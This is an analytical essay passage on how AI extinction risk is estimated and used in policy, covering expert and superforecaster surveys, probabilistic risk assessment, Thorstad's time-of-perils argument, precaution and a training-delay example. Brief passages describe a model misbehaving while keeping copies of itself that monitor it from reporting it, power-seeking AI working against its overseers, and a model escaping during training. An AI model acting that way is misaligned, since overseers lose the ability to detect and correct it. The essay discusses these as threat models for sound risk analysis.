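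Self-selected audiences can give very different answers. Attendees at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a similar question before the speakers began, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. The organisers had added the condition that AI development continue unimpeded, which may explain some of the difference.

A more serious problem is that the researchers contradict themselves on easier questions. In the latest survey, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. A machine that could do every task could do every occupation, so the two dates should be close. The organisers do not know why they are 56 years apart. If the wording of a question can shift forecasts about jobs that much, answers about extinction may be just as sensitive to it.

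Knowing how to build AI also doesn't mean knowing how societies respond to danger. The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk of catastrophe seriously, but much weaker evidence that its probability is 10% rather than 2% or 30%.

### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to combine knowledge of the subject with skill at prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the two groups to talk to each other, compete in teams for prizes, and converge on good predictions.

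The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion had not materially changed either group's views. Expectations about timing explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. When the superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate, which would put it above 1.5%.

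By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports:

| Benchmark | Probability experts gave to the actual result | Probability superforecasters gave |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
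| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave each result between two and three and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. The three results are not independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. They are a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about how fast AI improves, but little reason to trust them more about extinction, which depends on much more than how capable AI becomes.

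The Forecasting Research Institute asked about serious harm again between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that both experts and superforecasters now thought a major, deadly event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. This result doesn't replace the figures of 3% and 0.38%, because an event can kill many people without threatening the species. But it suggests that the two groups may disagree less about whether AI will do great harm than about how far the harm could spread.

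*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a method of reaching a group judgement in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Assuming cost-effective countermeasures, they still put five of the risks above 10%.

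These figures look far more alarming than those from the tournament, but they concern much smaller disasters. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defined catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina, whose cost Carlsmith puts at about $160 billion, would have met the financial threshold.

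### What individual figures refer to

Public debate depends more on the figures that well-known people give in interviews. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. It notes that people define "doom" differently. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

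Alex Turner's estimate is about one in three. NDTV Profit reports that he called it an intuitive assessment based on his experience, not the result of a formal model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he considered "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes figures from Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei.

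| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2026 | 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given |
| Turner | About 33% | Extinction, or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation | None given |
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None given |
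| Carlsmith, 2022 | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 |

Turner's percentage is more than three times Hinton's, but the two can't be compared directly because Turner's outcome is broader and has no date. If the risk stayed at Hinton's 10% per decade, the total would reach about 54% by 2100. Hinton did not claim that it would stay constant, so one figure can't be reliably converted into the other.

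People hear one another's estimates, so the fact that 10% comes up often does not confirm it. Language models are an extreme example. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. The models were trained on largely the same text, which probably includes news of the surveys, so their agreement adds almost nothing to what the surveyed researchers had already said.

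### Methods from engineering

Engineers can estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened by breaking it into smaller failures that happen often enough to count. The nuclear industry developed this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, in the 1970s.

Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If the generators fail independently, the reactor loses all power about once in 100,000 years. If instead one in ten generator failures has a cause that disables both, such as a flood, the reactor loses all power about once in 9,000 years. This kind of failure happened at Fukushima in 2011, when the tsunami flooded nearly all of the plant's backup generators.

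Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI in 2025. Safeguards for AI can fail together. For example, if a developer uses copies of a model to monitor it, one flaw might both make the model misbehave and stop the copies from reporting the misbehaviour.

The method works best for specific harms that happen repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt 100 frauds a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. The total loss is $10 million. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the loss triples to $30 million. Banks could check such a forecast within a year and correct whichever number was wrong. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published more detailed models of this kind for cyberattacks in 2025. A company would need similar estimates to apply a risk threshold rather than a capability threshold.

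Nobody can count failures in the same way for human extinction. AI also fails differently from a generator. Carlsmith points out that a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Such a system's record in testing could therefore be a poor guide to the risk.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep the engineers' way of dividing up an accident but do without the numbers. In a standard failure-mode analysis, engineers score each possible failure by how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Sienicki and Sienicki assign no such scores, and they do not estimate a probability of extinction. They trace paths from a hazard to an existential outcome and ask what would have to fail at each stage:

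1. A hazardous process involving AI has serious effects in the real world.
2. The effects spread widely.
3. People fail to intervene effectively.
4. Civilisation suffers a catastrophe.
5. Survivors cannot preserve or restore what a viable future requires.

Permanent disempowerment can also happen gradually, without passing through these stages. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face provides evidence about the first step but very little about the last.

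A government can use their analysis, dated 8 October, to decide what to investigate, but not to determine how worried to be. Food stocks, for example, matter to the fifth step whatever causes the catastrophe, and officials can measure them without predicting how AI will develop.

### Whether policy should rely on the numbers

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes. Astronomers have no such record of asteroids destroying civilisations, but they can estimate the risk by calculating orbits and counting craters. Forecasters of AI risk have neither a comparable set of past cases nor a well-tested theory, so they can rely only on personal judgement, and stating that judgement as a number makes it look more precise than it is.

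They also argued that nobody can tell who is good at forecasting such rare events. In the tournament, the experts gave humanity a 97% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it a 99.6% chance. Surviving the century would therefore favour the superforecasters by a Bayes factor of only about 1.03. If AI did cause extinction, the experts' forecast would have been much closer to the truth, but nobody would be left to learn from it.

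El Louadi argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. The argument is weak, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do AI research. A decade in which AI did most of the research and no explosion followed would be far better evidence.

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a decision implies a probability anyway. Carlsmith similarly writes that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even if they make no forecast. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise cost 1,000 units. The measure is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe without the measure is above 1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the probability were lower, even if no official has estimated it.

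The reply is correct, but it shows only which side of 1% the government is on and doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. A rough range can still be enough to decide on a measure. The measure's expected benefit is 3 units on the experts' figure of 3%, and 0.38 units on the superforecasters' figure. Both groups should support the measure if it costs 0.2 units and oppose it if it costs 5. Their disagreement matters only if the cost is between 0.38 and 3 units. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

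They also object that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and they count an expert's hunch about extinction as such a belief. Better arithmetic would not answer this objection, and it is a good reason to demand more than a survey result before banning a technology. But permitting the technology imposes its risk on people who object, and the belief that the risk is negligible is no less controversial.

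## How threshold arguments and probability estimates depend on each other

An expected-loss argument uses the probability of a catastrophe to justify action, while a threshold argument depends on the claim that action must come before it is too late. The two arguments need different evidence and support different policies.

| | Threshold argument | Expected-loss argument |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A capability level, and reasons to think that nobody could undo the effects of crossing it | The probability and size of a loss, and how much a measure would reduce it at what cost |
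| What would refute it | The effects are reversible, or nothing done beforehand changes them | The risk is much smaller than assumed, or the measure costs more than it saves |
| Timing | Act before the crossing | None, unless someone adds how the risk is spread over time |
| Policy | A rule triggered by a capability, such as a halt until safeguards exist | Any measure whose benefits exceed its costs |

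Carlsmith originally put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5% by 2070, a figure that is compatible with very different timings. If that risk were spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021, a perfect safeguard introduced in 2035 would still remove most of it. If all of it fell in 2028, the same safeguard would come too late.

The policies also fail in different ways. A rule triggered by a capability is easy for outsiders to check, but it requires nothing of a company whose model is dangerous but just below the threshold. Weighing costs and benefits covers every model, but a company that wants to go ahead can lower its risk estimate from 1% to 0.4%, and nobody can prove the new figure wrong.

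### Why very large expected values need a turning point

Some philosophers argue that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than work on problems such as poverty, because humanity's future could be very long. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high estimates of the risk usually weaken this argument, even though they seem to strengthen it.

He starts with a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century has the same value and the same probability r of extinction. The expected number of further centuries is

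(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to last four more centuries. Halving the risk in this century alone raises that to 4.5, a gain of half a century. Halving a risk of 2% also gains half a century. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only one century, because later centuries remain as dangerous as before.

If the risk instead drops to 0.01% per century after this one, humanity can expect 8,000 centuries. Halving this century's risk raises the figure to 9,000, a gain of 1,000 centuries rather than half a century. This assumption about falling risk is the time-of-perils view, on which existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the current period.

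Thorstad gives a general formula for a perilous period of N centuries. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, the gain in centuries is

f[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S,

where S is the number of centuries that humanity could expect once it was safe. The table applies the formula to halving a 20% risk.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perilous period of 1 century | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
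|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 41 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 410 | 135 | 0.5 |

The gain from reducing today's risk is large only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should do everything possible to survive it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and may do better to enjoy the time they have. Reducing today's risk therefore has astronomical value only if there is something close to a turning point, because surviving the next century or so must largely determine what happens afterwards.

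Making future centuries more valuable than this one does not remove the requirement. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, and the risk is otherwise 20% in every century, halving this century's risk is worth only 22.5 present centuries. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the forum version of Thorstad's paper, objects that a civilisation with far more energy could make each century over a billion times as valuable as this one. If value jumped a billionfold next century, halving this century's risk would be worth about 400 million present centuries, even if the risk stayed at 20% in every later century. The objection is correct, but such a jump would itself be a turning point.

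More modest claims do not depend on AI marking a turning point. Halving a 20% chance that eight billion people die saves 800 million lives in expectation, whatever happens in later centuries. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth taking for the sake of people alive today.

### Whether the risk would fall

People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. He examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall instead, and finds none strong enough to support a 2,000-fold drop, from 20% to 0.01%.

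One is that humanity will become wiser. Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, hopes that civilisation will develop virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks the idea lacks detail. He notes that several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population. A united world would therefore have at most about twenty times as many people to protect as one of these countries has now, and so at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction.

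Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, risk rises and then falls, as some economists think pollution does. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the dangers that worry most pessimists, such as engineered viruses and AI, come from technology. Safety research can also add to the danger, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could send one towards it. And countries may spend too little on safety because each would rather let others pay for it.

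Settling other planets would protect humanity from natural disasters, but Ord estimates the existential risk from these at only about one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that with enough settlements, a minority could survive and still have a long future. That may eventually be true, but Thorstad's calculation requires humanity to become safe within a few centuries, and he expects settling many star systems to take many millennia.

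Thorstad's critics have a better reply based on humanity's record of survival. If the risk were 20% per century, the chance of surviving even fifty centuries would be about 1 in 70,000, yet our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries. The risk must therefore have been far lower in the past. A commenter on Thorstad's post argues that anyone who believes the risk is high now has already accepted a surprising rise, and that a later fall would be no more surprising than a risk that stayed high for ever. Another replies that the risk could also keep rising, or rise and fall repeatedly. The record is therefore a good reason not to dismiss the time of perils, though it is little help in predicting how soon or how far the risk will fall.

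Even a small probability of such a fall has a large effect. If there is a 1% chance that the risk drops to 0.01% after this century, and it otherwise stays at 20%, halving this century's risk gains about ten centuries in expectation. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the gain is only about half a century. Thorstad does not expect a low probability to defeat longtermism on its own. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, he gives an example where a probability of 1 in 100,000 reduces the value of longtermist work by five orders of magnitude and still leaves it far ahead of the alternatives. He wants to combine several such reductions.

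*Extinction risk and longtermism* objects that a constant risk might be much lower than Thorstad's examples suggest. A lower risk would make the future longer and raise the value of reducing the risk by a fixed amount, but removing all of this century's risk would still be worth at most the value of one century. The essay also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to survival for a billion years. His point is harder for Thorstad to answer, because surviving that long would be practically impossible if the risk never fell.

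### Whether aligned AI would end the period

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals match what people want, might bring every other existential risk under control. He thinks it needs a paper of its own. *Duration of the time of perils* attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman the view that the time of perils will probably last only a few centuries. Some of his reasons do not depend on AI, such as cheap detection and sterilisation that would protect people from biological threats. But the list quoted in *The discount rate is not zero* also includes aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI, and AI police that enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

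*Charting the precipice*, David Bernard's report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, breaks the case for this view into 18 premises. They include that aligned AI would be able to deal with all other existential risks, would stay aligned indefinitely, and would never fall under the control of people who would misuse it. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the whole case would have a probability of about 0.0004%. At 75% each, the probability would be 0.6%.

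Bernard warns against taking these figures seriously. The premises are not independent, because an AI that could control engineered viruses could probably control many other dangers too. Some premises may also be unnecessary. Several are about whether the future would be good, including for animals and digital minds, so the risk could fall even if they were false. Rethink Priorities still considers a low probability reasonable for the whole case, but Shulman thinks humanity is more likely than not to reach a state in which the risk stays close to zero.

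Aligned AI that kept the world safe for a billion years would be a lock-in, and would work much like the AGI that enforces a constitution. Robin Hanson's objection that institutions and software decay applies equally to this AI and to a permanent dictatorship. So someone who doubts that AI could preserve a bad regime for a very long time should also doubt that it could keep existential risk at 0.01% for that long. Anyone who relies on AI to end the time of perils has therefore accepted much of the Irreversibility premise.

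Andreas Mogensen calculates how a short future raises the prior. This helps to show that people now may be unusually influential, but it gives no reason to expect safety afterwards.

### How much to give up for caution

A threshold argument without probabilities can show that a mistake would be permanent, but almost any technology could have some permanent effect, and so could refusing to use one. If regulators delay a cure for a disease, for example, the deaths during the delay are irreversible too. A rule against risking irreversible harm would therefore forbid both using the cure and delaying it.

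The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), rejects strong versions of that principle, which require regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. He argues that every option carries some risk, so these versions lead "in no directions at all".

Weaker versions of the precautionary principle are more useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Judging whether a measure is cost-effective means comparing its costs and benefits, which requires at least a rough estimate of how likely the damage is.

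In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposes two narrower principles that combine elements of both arguments. The first, which draws on the economics of waiting, is that regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm later when they do not know how large or likely it is. The second is that they should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible.

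*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for taking precautions against catastrophe. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of an enormous loss. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction sounds small, but it amounts to eight million expected deaths among people now alive. Politicians may also delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only much later. And regulators may face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that they cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.

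These principles are a workable middle way, but they do not remove the need for probabilities. Regulators still have to decide which worst cases deserve attention. When people feared that a particle accelerator might create a black hole and destroy the Earth, physicists could reply that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. Nobody has similar evidence about superintelligence, so its worst case is harder to dismiss. Regulators also need to limit how much they will give up to keep an option open, and a threshold argument can only help them judge when the option would expire.

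Economists' estimates of acceptable risk depend heavily on their assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates the risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for growth from transformative AI. In one set of calculations, with fairly high risk aversion, the planner accepts an immediate risk of no more than about 0.0028%, or 1 in 36,000. With lower risk aversion, the planner accepts a much higher risk, because growth can then raise well-being without limit. Two governments could therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

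### Whether to delay a training run

Suppose a company could start its largest training run now or spend six months on safety first. The company's figures in this example are invented.

The threshold argument helps the company find the last point at which it can safely stop. If the new model would become dangerous only when the public could use it, the company could train it now and postpone its release. If the model might escape during training, the company has to finish the safety work first. In either case, the company should continue only when tests show that its safeguards work, whatever the date. But the argument leads to the same advice whether the chance of an irreversible escape is one in ten or one in ten million, and the company cannot use it to tell whether six months is too short or too long.

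For the expected-loss argument, suppose the training run has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and six months of safety work would reduce that risk by a quarter. The delay then saves two million lives in expectation. If the model's medical uses would have saved 100,000 lives in those six months, the company should wait. The delay is not worthwhile if the original risk is below 0.005%.

If future generations count, the value of the delay again depends on whether this is a time of perils, with high risk now and much lower risk later. The delay lowers this century's risk by 0.025 percentage points. That reduction is worth about six weeks of civilisation if the total risk is 20% in every century for ever, but two and a half centuries if the risk falls to 0.01% after this century.

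The same assumption about a safer future can also count against waiting. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates state risks such as nuclear war, which accumulate for as long as a situation lasts, from step risks such as the first superintelligence, which come with a single transition. Ord estimates existential risk by 2100 at one in six overall and one in ten from AI, which leaves about one in fifteen for everything else. Spread evenly over a century, that is about 0.033 percentage points every six months. If aligned AI would remove these other risks and the company's delay postponed it by the full six months, waiting would add more risk than it removed. If other companies kept working and the delay postponed aligned AI by only a month, waiting would add about 0.006 points and still be the better choice.

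On Sunstein's approach, the company would treat the delay as a renewable option. It might announce which tests the safeguards must pass, wait six weeks, and extend the delay only if more work seemed likely to help. On the same assumptions, a six-week delay would lead to about 23,000 deaths and be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by even a hundredth. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2012), Sunstein also recommends margins of safety for some lesser risks. Here, that would mean stopping well before the model reached the level the company considered dangerous.

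The calculation leaves out who decides and who bears the risk. The company would choose the 0.1% figure itself and collect the revenue from starting early, while nearly all of the eight billion people in the calculation would have no say. An independent evaluator could check the safeguards and challenge the estimate, but a more accurate estimate would not mean those people had consented.
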